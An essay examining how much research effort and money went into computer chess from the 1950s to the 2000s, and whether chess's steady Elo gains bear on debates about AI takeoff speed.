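# How much effort went into computer chess, and what its gradual progress shows about faster-funded fields

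## The chess record and the objection that effort was small and flat

Computer chess is almost as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 Alan Turing published a program, worked out on paper, that could play a full game, and the first complete program to run on a machine followed in about 1957. Forty years later a computer beat the reigning world champion in a match. Few machine abilities have such a long numerical record. It runs from beginner play to play no human can match, and writers on artificial intelligence often cite it as evidence that AI improves gradually.

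One objection to using the record this way is that few people wrote chess programs, they had little money, and their number hardly grew, so their slow progress is weak evidence about a field where investment surges. Research effort means the people, working time, money and test computing that go into improving programs. The objection treats it as a confound, a factor that could explain the slow progress and so undermine the lesson people take from it.

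### The Elo scale and the record

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two ratings fixes the score to expect when the two sides meet. If the stronger side is ahead by d points, the usual formula for its expected share of the score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Take a chess engine (a program that chooses moves, as distinct from the computer it runs on) with a rating of 2,100, and let it play 100 games against an engine at 2,000. The gap is 100, the formula gives 0.64, and the stronger engine should collect about 64 points, say from 50 wins, 28 draws and 22 losses. Two beginners at 900 and 800 would divide their points in the same proportion, because only the gap enters the formula. A gap of 200 gives 76 percent and a gap of 400 gives 91.

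On this scale, a human beginner is rated about 800, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, from May 2014. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that machines reached the beginner's end of this range in 1957 and the top in 2006, 49 years later.

Both dates are less certain than they look. For the early one, AI Impacts relied on a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The graph shows a machine rated about 800 in 1957 and gives no source. Another graph, by L. Stephen Coles, shows a machine rated above 1,000 in around 1950, which is odd because Turing's paper program came out only in 1951. AI Impacts admits that it found no transparent sources for the low ratings and that it chose Moravec partly because he seemed more reliable than Coles.

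The upper end could be dated to 1997 or 2006. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a machine that IBM built for the purpose, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ under standard tournament time controls, though six games are too few to establish a higher rating. The later date comes from the SSDF list, the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has followed engines since 1984 by playing them against one another on standard hardware over thousands of games. In 2006 the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on that list and passed Kasparov's best rating of 2,851, at that time the highest any human had achieved. This comparison is also imperfect, because Rybka earned its rating against other engines rather than people. AI Impacts' page on crossing times uses 2006, while its *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the 1997 match as the moment when chess programs became superhuman.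 The crossing took 40 years if one counts a single special machine, or 49 if one counts only software that ran on ordinary computers.

The most quoted estimate of how fast chess engines improved comes from Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It put the gain at around fifty Elo points a year over four decades, with better hardware responsible for perhaps half. The SSDF list gives the same rate for 1985 to 2007. Coles (1994) calculated about forty a year since 1960, and the endpoints that AI Impacts chose imply 43. At fifty points a year, the best engine scores about 57 percent against the previous year's best, a margin that a spectator would hardly notice, and about 95 percent against the best engine of ten years earlier.

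Ratings also rose smoothly. AI Impacts fitted a straight line to the SSDF ratings from 1984 to 2018 and looked for jumps, measuring each in years of progress at the usual rate. It found none of ten years or more. The largest, in 2008, was four years, and it coincided with both a change of test hardware and a strong new version of Rybka. AI Impacts took these ratings from Wikipedia without verifying them, but the other lists show no sign of a jump that these ratings missed in the decades before 2006.

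Chess progress is called "smooth" and "steady" when it is measured in Elo points, but Grace warns that progress which slows on one measure always accelerates on some other. As an engine's speed repeatedly doubles, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its rating rises linearly. Elo is a natural choice because it tracks who wins, but there are other measures.

### Why chess comes into the takeoff dispute

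Takeoff is the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the dispute is over how fast and how smooth it will be. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) records an early exchange between the economist Robin Hanson and the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects an abrupt change. Yudkowsky's best-known later opponent, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, expects a "soft" takeoff. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises this as a continuous ramp-up of both investment and capability, with no huge jumps and with large economic effects well before AI reaches human level. The dispute matters in practice because, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, someone who expects a slow takeoff has less reason to get every technical detail right in advance and more reason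 to build up the capacity to steer governments and companies.

Chess bears on one argument in particular. Yudkowsky holds that the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee is immense and the distance from an average person to Einstein trivial, so an AI that has covered the first should cross the second very quickly. Alexander, on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, spelled out how quickly: an AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might match an average person on one day and Einstein on the next. He had found this convincing until he saw Grace's data. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, pointed out that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better human players before they got past Kasparov. Go and poker looked similar to her, and backgammon took about two decades. If narrow programs cross the human range slowly, she reasoned, general AI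 may well do so too. (The chart she printed was Coles's, whose right-hand end was a projection from about 1993. The projection turned out roughly correct.)

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, drew a different lesson from the same line in a 2018 post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. Computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially, yet ratings rose only linearly. He argued that if designing better machines is like chess in this respect, a machine that improves its own design will not set off an intelligence explosion. In September 2021, Christiano cited the SSDF list as an example of how technology usually progresses while arguing with Yudkowsky over takeoff, in an exchange that the two of them and Cotra later published. The day before, Christiano had asked Yudkowsky how he pictured the graph of chess engine quality over time. Yudkowsky guessed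 that it had a small jump around Deep Blue, among other bends, and added that he didn't think he had strong opinions about what the chess trend should look like.

None of these uses of the record includes a count of the people who produced it. Felten's exponential inputs are computing and algorithms, and he does not mention programmers or budgets. Grace's 2015 post lists several ways general AI might differ from board games, such as a larger role for algorithms or training data and better scaling with hardware, but does not list the amount of investment.

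### The premises of the objection

Written out in full, the objection runs:

1. The research effort behind computer chess was small.
2. It stayed roughly constant over the decades of the record.
3. A field's rate of progress depends on the effort that goes into it.
4. Effort in AI is large and rising fast.
5. So the pace of chess is weak evidence about the pace of AI.

This argument combines remarks that several people made for other purposes, and some of them would reject its conclusion. No single author makes the whole argument.

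The economist Robin Hanson came closest to claiming that effort was small. In his 2013 Overcoming Bias post *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, he contrasted computer hardware, which huge companies make, with algorithms, which he thought came from "many small artisans who watch and copy each other". But he was writing about algorithms in general, with Grace's chess figures as part of his evidence, and many small artisans can together do a lot of work. In an online discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one reader instead assumed that chess and Go show what happens when a lot of effort goes into a narrow problem. Christiano thought that Go had received much less development effort than chess. None of the three gave a figure for the effort.

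The usual source for the claim that effort was constant is a passage in Grace's 2013 survey, which supports much less than the objection needs. Grace wrote that even when we don't know the numbers of people working on a problem, "we can probably assume that these remain roughly stable over short spans of years". She used this assumption to interpret sudden improvements: if a program gets much better within a year or two, the workforce is unlikely to have grown as sharply, so the improvement probably has another cause. The assumption is reasonable over two years, but Grace did not extend it to forty, where it would be a guess.

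Steady progress also doesn't imply steady effort. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the example of Intel, which put exponentially more researcher-hours and inflation-adjusted money into each successive generation of chips while computing power kept doubling at the same pace. Someone who saw only the curve of computing power couldn't tell how steeply research spending had risen. Effort in computer chess could likewise have grown while programs gained a steady fifty Elo points a year.

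Yudkowsky also makes the most forceful case that progress depends on effort. He argues that the doubling time of computer chips depends on the engineers, not on calendar time. He imagines researchers who think a million times faster than humans and so do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Hardly anyone would expect them to need another eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips. For chess, he proposes modelling strength as a function of computing power and the cumulative time engineers have spent on the algorithms, rather than simply as a trend over calendar time.

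His thought experiment is about faster researchers, but the objection is about adding more of them, which he is much less optimistic about. In a footnote he suspects that in science "social factors dilute average contributions around as fast as new researchers can be added", and he mentions another possible explanation, that the problems get harder as the easy ones run out. Under either explanation, investment could grow exponentially while annual progress stayed flat. Hanson has a different reason for doubt. Programmers may always have plenty of decent ideas and lack only the computing power to explore them. Progress would then depend on better hardware, and algorithms would improve with less research funding too, "if just a bit later". If Hanson is right about chess, a tenfold larger workforce might have changed the record rather little. So it is plausible that more effort speeds up progress,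 but it is quite uncertain by how much, and the objection depends on the size of that effect.

The least contested premise is that AI attracts large investment. Grace expected that mature AI would attract investment to match its high value. Christiano, the gradualist in the 2021 exchange, described deep learning as an industry that was scaling up rapidly and raising tens of billions of dollars. Rising investment is part of the soft takeoff he predicts, so the two sides can agree that investment is growing and still disagree about whether it makes progress abrupt.

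Grace came closest to this conclusion two years before she used chess to argue for a slow crossing. She wrote that raw rates of improvement "are not necessarily strong indicators" of what follows human-level AI, because superhuman AI would make for more productive researchers and draw more investment. This is milder than saying that we can learn little from the pace of chess. She also suggested that because effort varies a great deal between present-day problems, we can study how progress responds to it and work out what to expect when the inputs change.

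### Level and growth

"Small" describes how much effort there is at a given time, and "constant" describes how that amount changes. People easily confuse the two claims, perhaps because a neglected field sounds like one where nothing changes, but either can be true without the other, and they support different conclusions.

Two invented histories show how small effort differs from flat effort. In the first, twenty people worked on chess programs in both 1960 and 2000. In the second, the number grew from twenty to two thousand. Effort was small throughout both histories compared with an industry of a hundred thousand researchers. If ratings rose by fifty points a year in both, the first history would show only what a small, steady group of programmers produced, and we could only guess what would have happened if their number had multiplied. In the second, ratings would have risen at the same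 steady rate while the number of programmers grew a hundredfold. Chess would then be an example of gradual progress during a surge in effort, and gradualists could cite it with more confidence than before.

So the objection that we can't learn about surges from chess requires effort to have been constant, not just small. If effort was small, a serious workforce might have cut the 49 years from beginner to superhuman play to twenty, or ten. But to argue that progress was linear because the inputs were steady, and that it might accelerate in a field with surging inputs, an objector needs evidence that effort was constant. The length and smoothness of takeoff are both in dispute, but they are separate questions, and the size of the chess workforce in any one year is mainly evidence about length.

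A small effort can even be a reason to expect less smooth progress. When Yudkowsky brought up the sudden advance of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, Christiano answered that so much progress was possible because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". He thinks big jumps become rarer as a technology matters more and attracts more investment. By that reasoning, if chess really was neglected, its smooth record is mildly surprising, and the objector can't assume that a better-funded chess field would have advanced in leaps.

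Cumulative effort also grows even when the workforce stays constant. Yudkowsky's proposed model uses cumulative time, and twenty people working for forty years accumulate 800 person-years, four times their total after the first ten. Each programmer builds on what earlier ones published. But with a constant workforce, the total grows by a smaller percentage each year, whereas in a field whose workforce doubles every few years, the total keeps doubling too. The objector has this difference in mind when comparing chess with AI.

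Telling whether effort stayed flat or grew requires figures for people and money at several dates, and Grace explains why these are scarce. Ideally, one would know how much improvement a year of an intelligent person's time produces. But "inputs are generally harder to measure than outputs", and most of the data she gathered is about outputs. Even when a chess project clearly has a single author, an outsider can't tell how many hours that person spends on it, or how much of the insight comes from a wider community. Robert Houdart, whose engine Houdini led the ratings when she wrote, told an interviewer that two decades earlier a programmer had to invent every part of an engine from nothing, and that the open culture of the internet had since helped him a great deal. A head count would leave out that help and record Houdini as one man's work.

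## How many people worked on computer chess

Nobody took a census of chess programmers, so any estimate of their number relies on indirect evidence, mainly tournament entry lists, the names credited on particular programs, and the output of the field's own journal. Each source is weak alone, but they agree on the broad trend. In the 1960s only a handful of people worked on chess programs at any one time. By the 1980s there were dozens of serious programmers and many more hobbyists, and from then on growth slowed or stopped. The estimates below are in full-time equivalents, so two people each working half-time on chess count as one.

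### Before the tournaments

There are no entry lists for the first two decades, only a short list of known groups. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a social history of the field, mentions Alan Turing and his colleagues at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the IBM programmer Alex Bernstein, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw, who worked together. He also describes a program by John McCarthy and a colleague named Kotok, a Soviet program from Alexander Kronrod's institute, and Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt and others wrote at MIT and which in 1967 became the first program to beat a human in official tournament play. These are six groups in about twenty years, and they did not all work at the same time.

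Limited access to computers kept down the number of people working on computer chess. In 1965, few computers could play anything like real chess. Kronrod said that year that chess was the drosophila of AI, because he had to justify the expensive machine time he was using for it. The fruit fly in Ensmenger's title comes from that remark.

This list of people is surely incomplete. According to *The First Computer Chess Championship in the USA*, talented amateurs did much of the field's early work without documenting it. But an amateur in 1960 needed access to an institution's computer, so there were probably few of them.

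### Tournament entries

Records are better from 1970, when the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held the first tournament for chess programs alone. Newborn (2020), who helped organise it, names six programs and eleven authors in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess*. The Chess Programming Wiki's *ACM 1971* lists eight programs by sixteen people for 1971. The number of programs entered rose to twelve in 1975, according to the wiki's *ACM 1975*, and to sixteen in 1981, according to its standings for that year. *The 21st ACM North American computer chess championship* reports only ten in 1990. The ACM held its last championship in 1994.

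By 1981, microcomputers had given programmers other places to compete, so the ACM series alone can't show that interest peaked around then. ICGA's *Third PCW Exhibition* lists six programs that played at a London computer show in 1978 and nine that played a year later. (The ICGA is the International Computer Games Association, founded in 1977 as the International Computer Chess Association, or ICCA.) The first World Microcomputer Chess Championship, held in London in 1980, had 12 entrants. According to ICGA's *World Microcomputer Chess Championship*, later championships had between 11 and 15 entrants until 1985 and between six and nine in the late 1980s. The number then rose to 28 in 1993 and 34 in 1997, before falling to 14 in 2000.

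The field at the World Computer Chess Championship, which admitted computers of any size, changed less in size during the same years. ICGA's *World Computer Chess Championship* lists 24 entrants in both 1989 and 1995, and 30 in 1999. The field then shrank to 18 in 2002 and 10 in 2010.

Entries therefore rose from 1970 to the late 1990s, then fell by half or more. How closely did the number of people working on chess follow the same pattern?

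Travel accounts for some of the variation in turnout. Marsland, then president of the ICCA, wrote in *The Future of Computer Chess* (1995) that when the microcomputer championship was in Europe, nine in ten participants could drive there and stay in budget hotels. The lowest turnout, six, was in Dallas in 1986, between events in Amsterdam with 11 entrants and Rome with nine. Jakarta drew 27 in 1996, compared with 33 in Paderborn the year before and 34 in Paris the year after. But distance can't explain the large swings. Of the two championships held in France, Lyon in 1990 had 12 entrants and Paris in 1997 had 34. The two held in London, twenty years apart, had 12 and 14. The surge of the mid-1990s therefore looks real, and so does some decline after it.

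Local entrants inflated the 1995 figure somewhat, since the event was also Paderborn's annual tournament. The Chess Programming Wiki's *WMCCC 1995* lists 34 programs from eleven countries, 14 of them German. The ICGA counts one program fewer.

Sponsors and organisers also influenced the numbers. The ICCA's treasurer explained in an online discussion, *ICCA issues* (Beal, 1997), that the association asked sponsors of the open world championship to pay the expenses of as many non-commercial participants as they seemed willing to support, while commercial participants paid an entry fee. So the number of amateurs depended partly on how generous the sponsor was. Marsland recalls that the organisers of the first world championship, in Stockholm in 1974, tried to find at least one competitor from each contributing country, so the spread of countries that year is partly a result of their recruiting.

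Some programmers chose to stay away. Mac Hack, which Newborn describes as the strongest program of the time, did not play in 1970. Greenblatt later said he was busy and contests between computers did not excite him much; he preferred to enter local human tournaments whenever he was ready. Others worked where Western organisers hardly saw them. Schaeffer's (2021) list of participants' memoirs includes one by Ingo Althöfer on the little-known history of computer chess in East Germany. In 1989 the ICCA's journal carried a report on the first international chess-computer tournament in the USSR, according to the bibliography dblp.

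After 2000 the championships became a worse guide to how many people worked on computer chess. Programmers had to attend in person and operate their programs at a physical board, and strict rules required each program to be original work. Many strong engines did not enter. Private organisers ran tournaments without these conditions, which anyone with a good personal computer could do. The fall from 30 entrants to ten therefore exaggerates any decline in the number of people writing engines.

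Adding up entries from different events would count some programs more than once, because one program could enter several events. The 24 entrants in Hong Kong in May 1995 and the 33 in Paderborn that October included fewer than 57 separate programs.

### Teams and spare time

Estimating the number of people from the number of programs requires knowing team sizes. A complete list exists for 1971, when the eight entries had between one and four authors each, with an average of two. For other years, the best source is a forum post, *Some history* (Seifriz, 1999), which names who wrote the winner and runner-up at nearly every ACM championship. This sample might lean towards bigger teams if bigger teams win more often.

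Even so, the teams were small. Northwestern University's Chess, the program that dominated the 1970s, started as two separate student projects, according to a history of the 1970 tournament by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, published by ChessBase. Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen, both undergraduates, wrote one program in 1968. David Slate, a graduate student in physics, heard about it and wrote his own. The three joined forces in 1969, Gorlen left the university the next year, and from then on Chess was mostly the work of two people. It won eight of the first ten ACM championships.

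Its rivals had teams of about the same size. *The World Computer Championships* credits three people with Kaissa, the Soviet program that won the first world championship: Mikhail Donskoy, Vladimir Arlazarov and Anatoly Uskov. A 1970 Soviet paper on programming a computer to play chess had five authors, including Arlazarov and Uskov, so the wider group was somewhat larger. Two people, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon, built Belle, which ran on special chess hardware and won most of the ACM events around 1980. Seifriz lists three authors for Cray Blitz and six for HiTech, a machine that Hans Berliner's group entered in 1985. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, had five in 1988.

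Commercial programs for microcomputers needed even fewer people. In 1990 Mephisto, whose only listed author was Richard Lang, tied for first place with Deep Thought, which had a team of five. M Chess, the runner-up in 1991, was also one man's program, and so was Zarkov in 1994. Programs credited to a single person won 17 of the 19 Dutch open championships between 1981 and 1999.

The leading teams had between one and six members throughout, and they did not grow steadily. If anything, the largest were the hardware projects of the mid-1980s, after which one person with an ordinary computer could write a strong program. Any growth in the field came from an increase in the number of teams.

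Most of these people did not work on chess full time. Tony Marsland, who entered his own program in 1970, worked on it in his spare time at Bell Telephone Laboratories after he left graduate school. Slate and Atkin complained in 1977 that with proper programming tools one could do in a day "a job that had been put off for years". They were mainly complaining about tools, but work that people put off for years is usually not their paid job. *2024 world computer chess championships (2024)* describes the entrants of 1974 as a mixture of academics, company researchers and home hobbyists, who would have had very different amounts of time for chess.

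The ICCA had to draw a line between amateurs and professionals, and its rule of thumb says something about the 1990s. As Beal describes it, an individual still counted as an amateur if less than 25 percent of his income came from selling chess programs. A rule like that is only necessary when a fair number of people fall somewhere in between. (One entrant who ran a software company argued that he was an amateur by this test, and resented it when the ICCA disagreed.)

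At the other end were authors who made a living from their programs. The Computer History Museum's *Micros Improve and Compete* explains that chess software manufacturers funded the microcomputer championships, hoping a good result would increase sales, and that the top programmers refined their code each year to win the next title. Chess computers sold well enough to support full-time work. It is harder to establish how many people did this work, because companies had no reason to publish their staffing, and an entry list would not normally name the people who tested a product or designed its circuit boards.

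### Members, journal pages and papers

Beal recounts that people who had written their own chess programs founded the ICCA as a kind of club, but neither he nor the Chess Programming Wiki's *ICGA Journal* gives a membership total. The wiki article says only that members were individuals, universities and companies. A total would in any case mix programmers with readers. One man who replied to Beal's post had been a happy and quiet member since the early 1980s. He said he looked forward to each issue of the journal but did not mention a program.

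For 1978, dblp's *Journal of the International Computer Games Association, Volume 1* lists two issues totaling 45 pages, mostly tournament news. By 1985 the journal was quarterly, and dblp's *Journal of the International Computer Games Association, Volume 8* lists ten items on 39 pages in the first issue. If the other three issues were as long, the journal ran to about 156 pages that year. Haworth (2002) writes in *The ICGA and the ICGA Journal* that a typical issue has about 60 pages for contributions, which is consistent with the roughly 250 pages a year given on a poster for ICGA's *World Computer Chess Championship*.

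On these numbers, the journal more than tripled in length in its first seven years and then grew by about 60 percent in the next seventeen. The number of teams seems to have followed the same pattern of early growth and later levelling. But the journal's length is weak evidence, because editors choose it, nine of the 39 pages in that 1985 issue were news and tournament reports, and later volumes also covered other games.

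Counts of academic papers are even vaguer. Ensmenger mentions hundreds over the half-century, or roughly five to twenty a year. Papers mostly reflect work at universities. Commercial authors had good reason to keep useful tricks secret, and in Ensmenger's judgement even IBM never explained Deep Blue's workings to the research community's satisfaction. A paper count would therefore understate the work done in the 1980s and 1990s, when much of it was moving from universities to companies and homes. Ensmenger reports that by the 1990s a growing number of AI researchers considered chess a dead end, so academic interest may have been shrinking while the tournaments were at their largest.

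He also says that programmers developed thousands of working chess programs, including hundreds that amateurs and professionals wrote for microcomputers. Only about thirty competed at the biggest tournaments.

His explanation is that a basic chess program is easy to write. Nearly all of them use minimax, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move that leaves the program best off if the opponent answers as well as possible. Peter Jennings fitted such a program into 1,024 bytes of memory in 1976. The scoring code is separate from the rest, so a beginner can change it with little risk of breaking anything, then play some games to see whether the change helped. Thousands of home computer owners took up chess programming as a hobby from the late 1970s.

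Whether to count hobbyists makes a great difference to the total. If 2,000 hobbyists each spent two hours a week on their programs, they would add 100 full-time equivalents, probably more than all the serious authors together. But most of them were writing something that already existed, and work on a club-level program did nothing to make the best engine stronger. The objection about research effort concerns the work that raised the record, so it's better to leave hobbyists out, though some of the best commercial authors must have started among them.

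### Shared ideas and open code

Chess programmers learned from each other, which a headcount of separate teams doesn't capture. The Computer History Museum's *Shall We Play a Game?* says that researchers typically worked independently but used tournaments to exchange ideas. David Levy, the British chess master who commentated at the ACM events, thought this exchange was the main reason programs got stronger each year. He recalled that the programmers talked during the games and went home knowing how everyone else had solved the same problems.

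Newborn gives the example of iterative deepening, which came from Peter Frey, a professor at Northwestern. A program using it searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and uses each result to guide the next search. Newborn says that it took programs from a good club standard to almost master level in a year or two, but Frey isn't on any of the winning teams on Seifriz's list. A headcount also includes some duplicated effort, because several people seem to have independently invented alpha–beta pruning, which lets a program skip lines of play that can't affect its choice.

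Open-source engines, whose authors publish the complete code, changed this further. Robert Hyatt moved from Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer, to an open-source engine called Crafty. Grace describes how much a later author, Robert Houdart, took from such engines for Houdini. Houdart said that IPPOLIT, an open engine, provided "a whole array of search and evaluation techniques", and that another, Stockfish, inspired the way Houdini uses several processor threads at once. He did all the development himself, but people around the world sent him positions that Houdini handled badly, and some gave him hardware for testing.

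A count of authors for 2012 would include Stockfish's developers once, for their own engine, although their work had improved at least two engines. It would leave out the people who sent in positions. The same number of authors could achieve more than in 1990, because a newcomer could start from published code instead of spending a year or two reinventing it. Stockfish later used volunteers' computers for testing, which made it even harder to define who was on the team.

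This may have been less new than Houdart's memory of starting from nothing implies. Ensmenger describes habitual code-sharing in the home computer clubs of the 1970s, and Newborn and Levy remember people exchanging ideas generously at tournaments. Openness may have declined in between. Beal recalls fierce arguments between commercial participants in the decade before 1997, when titles and sales were at stake, and people in that position are less likely to share their best ideas.

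Grace did not find that ratings rose faster once open code became common, as one would expect if it multiplied everyone's effort. After the jump of 2008, she saw no notable change in her ratings data up to 2013. She concluded that there was no recent general improvement to credit to open source, whatever individual authors said about its value.

But her data for those last years is poor. One of the lists she used, the Computer Chess Ratings List (CCRL), was experimenting with its rating method, and on another all the top engines lost about 200 points at once in 2012, which can only be an adjustment. Changes of that size could easily hide a moderate gain from sharing. Houdart's testimony is decent evidence that open code saved him work, but its effect on the field as a whole is uncertain.

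Rating lists might offer a way to count engines after 2000, when tournament entries stop being useful for this. Grace used the lists to measure strength but did not count the distinct engines on them. A count would need to group versions of the same engine, which the lists rate separately (she compares Rybka 1.1 with Rybka 4.1), and identify lightly altered copies of public code, which may appear under new names. Without these corrections, even a long list might represent only a few independent authors.

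### Estimates by period

Each estimate in the table is the product of three quantities: the number of serious programs under development in a typical year, the number of people per program, and the share of a full working week that each person spent on chess. From the 1970s on, the low estimate uses the largest tournament field mentioned above for each decade as the number of programs, which assumes that every serious program entered that tournament.

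The high numbers are guesses, with one rough check. If Ensmenger's "hundreds" of microcomputer programs were 500, spread over 25 years, and an author worked on each for five years, about 100 would have been active at any one time. The estimate of people per program falls from 2 to 1.5 in the 1990s because one-person commercial engines had become common. The lower limit on working time rises from a quarter to a third in the 1980s, when more authors began to make a living from chess, and returns to a quarter in the 2000s.

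| Period | Entrants per tournament | Active programs assumed | People per program | Share of full time | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s–60s | no tournaments | 2–5 | 2–3 | 1/4–1/2 | 1 | 8 |
| 1970s | 6–12 | 12–40 | 2 | 1/4–1/2 | 6 | 40 |
| 1980s | 6–24 | 24–100 | 2 | 1/3–1/2 | 16 | 100 |
| 1990s | 10–34 | 34–150 | 1.5 | 1/3–1/2 | 17 | 110 |
| 2000s | 10–18 | 18–200 | 1.5 | 1/4–1/2 | 7 | 150 |

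*The last two columns are in full-time equivalents. Hobbyists who were not trying to compete with the best programs are left out.*

Any single entry in the last two columns could reasonably be too high or too low by a factor of two. Comparisons between neighbouring decades are somewhat more reliable than the entries themselves, because a mistake about, for example, how much spare time programmers had would probably affect both decades in the same direction.

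The rise from the 1960s to the 1980s is the most secure result. Even the high estimate for the 1960s is only half the low estimate for the 1980s, and it's hard to imagine a correction that would reverse their order. Both estimates nearly triple between the 1970s and the 1990s, or grow by about five percent a year. They hardly change from the 1980s to the 1990s, because there were more programs but fewer people working on each. A different assumption about team size could turn this into growth of about 50 percent, so the most one can say is that the number of people stayed roughly level.

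The evidence doesn't show whether the number of people working on computer chess rose or fell in the 2000s. Tournament records suggest that it peaked in the 1990s and then declined, but it may have kept rising if most programmers had moved online. Counting the independent engines on the rating lists, with copies removed, would do more to settle this than further tournament records.

The five periods add up to a total of about 500 to 4,000 person-years of work on computer chess up to 2010, which supports the claim that the effort was small. An organisation with a thousand researchers would do that much work in six months to four years.

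The claim that effort was constant is wrong for the first half of the record and roughly right for the second. From 1985 to about 2006, when the SSDF list provides the most reliable evidence of smooth progress, the number of people working on computer chess may well have stayed within a factor of two. In the two decades before that, it grew several times over. Yet the usual estimates show ratings rising by forty to fifty points a year in both periods, so the extra people of the 1970s and early 1980s did not obviously speed up progress. The early ratings are too rough to make this strong evidence, and programmers were also getting faster computers throughout.

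## How much money was spent

Few of these people had a budget for chess. Employers paid them for other work, universities supported them as students or researchers, and the owners of large computers let them use spare hours. A consumer industry also existed from 1977, and its sales were far larger than any known grant or prize, but it supported only a handful of programmers. Most of the sums on record are therefore prices and revenues, and using them to estimate the money spent on better programs requires several assumptions.

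### Salaries and computers from other budgets

The reported cost of a strong chess machine could be very low. Belle began as software, and Condon designed its special hardware after he joined Thompson on the project at Bell Laboratories, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* calls Belle a $17,000 machine, while *a short history of computer chess* values its chips at about $20,000. Neither figure seems to include the two men's time. Bell Laboratories paid their salaries while they worked on Belle and on other joint projects, such as promoting the programming language C for AT&T's switching system. Even half a year of each man's time would probably have cost more than the parts.

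In 1982 Belle beat Cray Blitz, which was running on a supercomputer worth $10 million, nearly 600 times as much as Belle. Cray Blitz's developers did not have to buy the supercomputer, so its price is a poor measure of what Cray Blitz cost. Spread over five years of continuous use, $10 million comes to about $230 an hour. At that rate, a tournament of five games, each lasting five hours, would use less than $6,000 of machine time. Another 200 hours of testing would bring the year's total to about $50,000, roughly the cost of employing one person at the time. Electricity and operators would add to this, but an owner who lends a computer that would otherwise stand idle gives up very little. In the 1960s machine time was scarcer, so a borrowed hour was more likely to displace someone else's work.

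Berliner's article about HiTech acknowledged sponsorship from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) under a contract monitored by an Air Force laboratory. He gave the contract's number but not its value or the cost of building HiTech, and the contract may also have covered other research in the same department. If we guess that the group's six members spent half their time on HiTech for three years, they put in nine person-years, worth perhaps one to two million dollars at 2020 prices. HiTech would then have cost far more than Belle's parts, and nearly all of the difference would be wages.

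Berliner's own salary was a long-term expense. According to Carnegie Mellon University, he received his doctorate there in 1975, worked as a senior research scientist until he retired in 1998, and was at the centre of computer chess research for two decades. Probably few other academics were supported for so long to work on chess. Students did much of the remaining work, and a university pays students less than engineers, so actual spending was probably lower than the value of the work.

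### Prizes

The best-known prize was the Fredkin Prize, which Carnegie Mellon administered. The Chess Programming Wiki lists three awards. Thompson and Condon received $5,000 for the first machine to play at master level, and the five graduate students who built Deep Thought received $10,000 in 1989 for reaching international master level. The last award, $100,000 for beating a world champion, went to three of Deep Blue's creators in 1997, 17 years after the prize began (Los Angeles Times, *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*). By then, inflation had roughly halved its value. The three awards total $115,000, or less than $7,000 a year over those 17 years.

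Tournament prizes were smaller still. The ACM championship of 1991 paid out $8,000, half of it to the winner, and twelve teams took part.

These prizes seem too small to have been a reason to hire anyone, although a prize can attract more work than it pays for when several teams compete for it. Suppose a team of five in 1980 thought it had a one-in-three chance of winning the top Fredkin award. Its expected winnings would have been about $33,000, or less than $400 per person per year over 17 years. Prestige must have mattered more to both the programmers and the employers who let them take part.

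### The market for chess computers

Much larger sums came from the public, through sales of chess computers. In an interview in *Thank You, Mr. Spock!* (Grottling, 1988), Sid Samole, who owned a hearing-aid company called Fidelity, said that in 1976 he saw Mr Spock play chess against a computer in an episode of *Star Trek*. The next morning he mentioned it to his secretary, whose boyfriend, Ronald Nelson, was writing a chess program in his spare time. Samole hired Nelson at once. Fidelity showed its first chess computer in January 1977. Its revenue doubled that year and reached $40 million by 1980.

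Fidelity had sold about three million chess computers by 1988, including 600,000 of one model, the Chess Challenger 7. These are Samole's own figures, and some of the $40 million the company earned in 1980 came from hearing aids, which it sold until 1985. But even if only half came from chess, that was more than any plausible total for academic grants.

Competitors soon followed. The world had five leading manufacturers, according to a German report on the 1981 world microcomputer championship, reproduced on schaakcomputers.nl. The youngest was Hegener & Glaser, a Munich electronics company that sold chess computers under the name Mephisto. By 1990 Mephisto had about 85 percent of the German market, according to *Neues aus Nürnberg* (Ketterling, 1990), a report from the Nuremberg toy fair. But Saitek had the largest sales worldwide, according to *Von Fidelity zu Saitek* (Canetti, 1990). Saitek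 and Novag, another main brand, both operated from Hong Kong.

The boom was short. Samole thought in 1988 that the industry would never again match the revenues of its first years. Home computers were becoming common, and a collector's history, *FIDELITY WELCOME MESSAGE*, explains that chess software for them cost a fraction of the price of an equally strong chess computer. Fidelity lost heavily, and Hegener & Glaser bought it in 1989. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Hegener & Glaser* gives an estimated price of $4.5 million, although other accounts put it nearer $7 million. Either price was a small fraction of Fidelity's revenue in its peak year.

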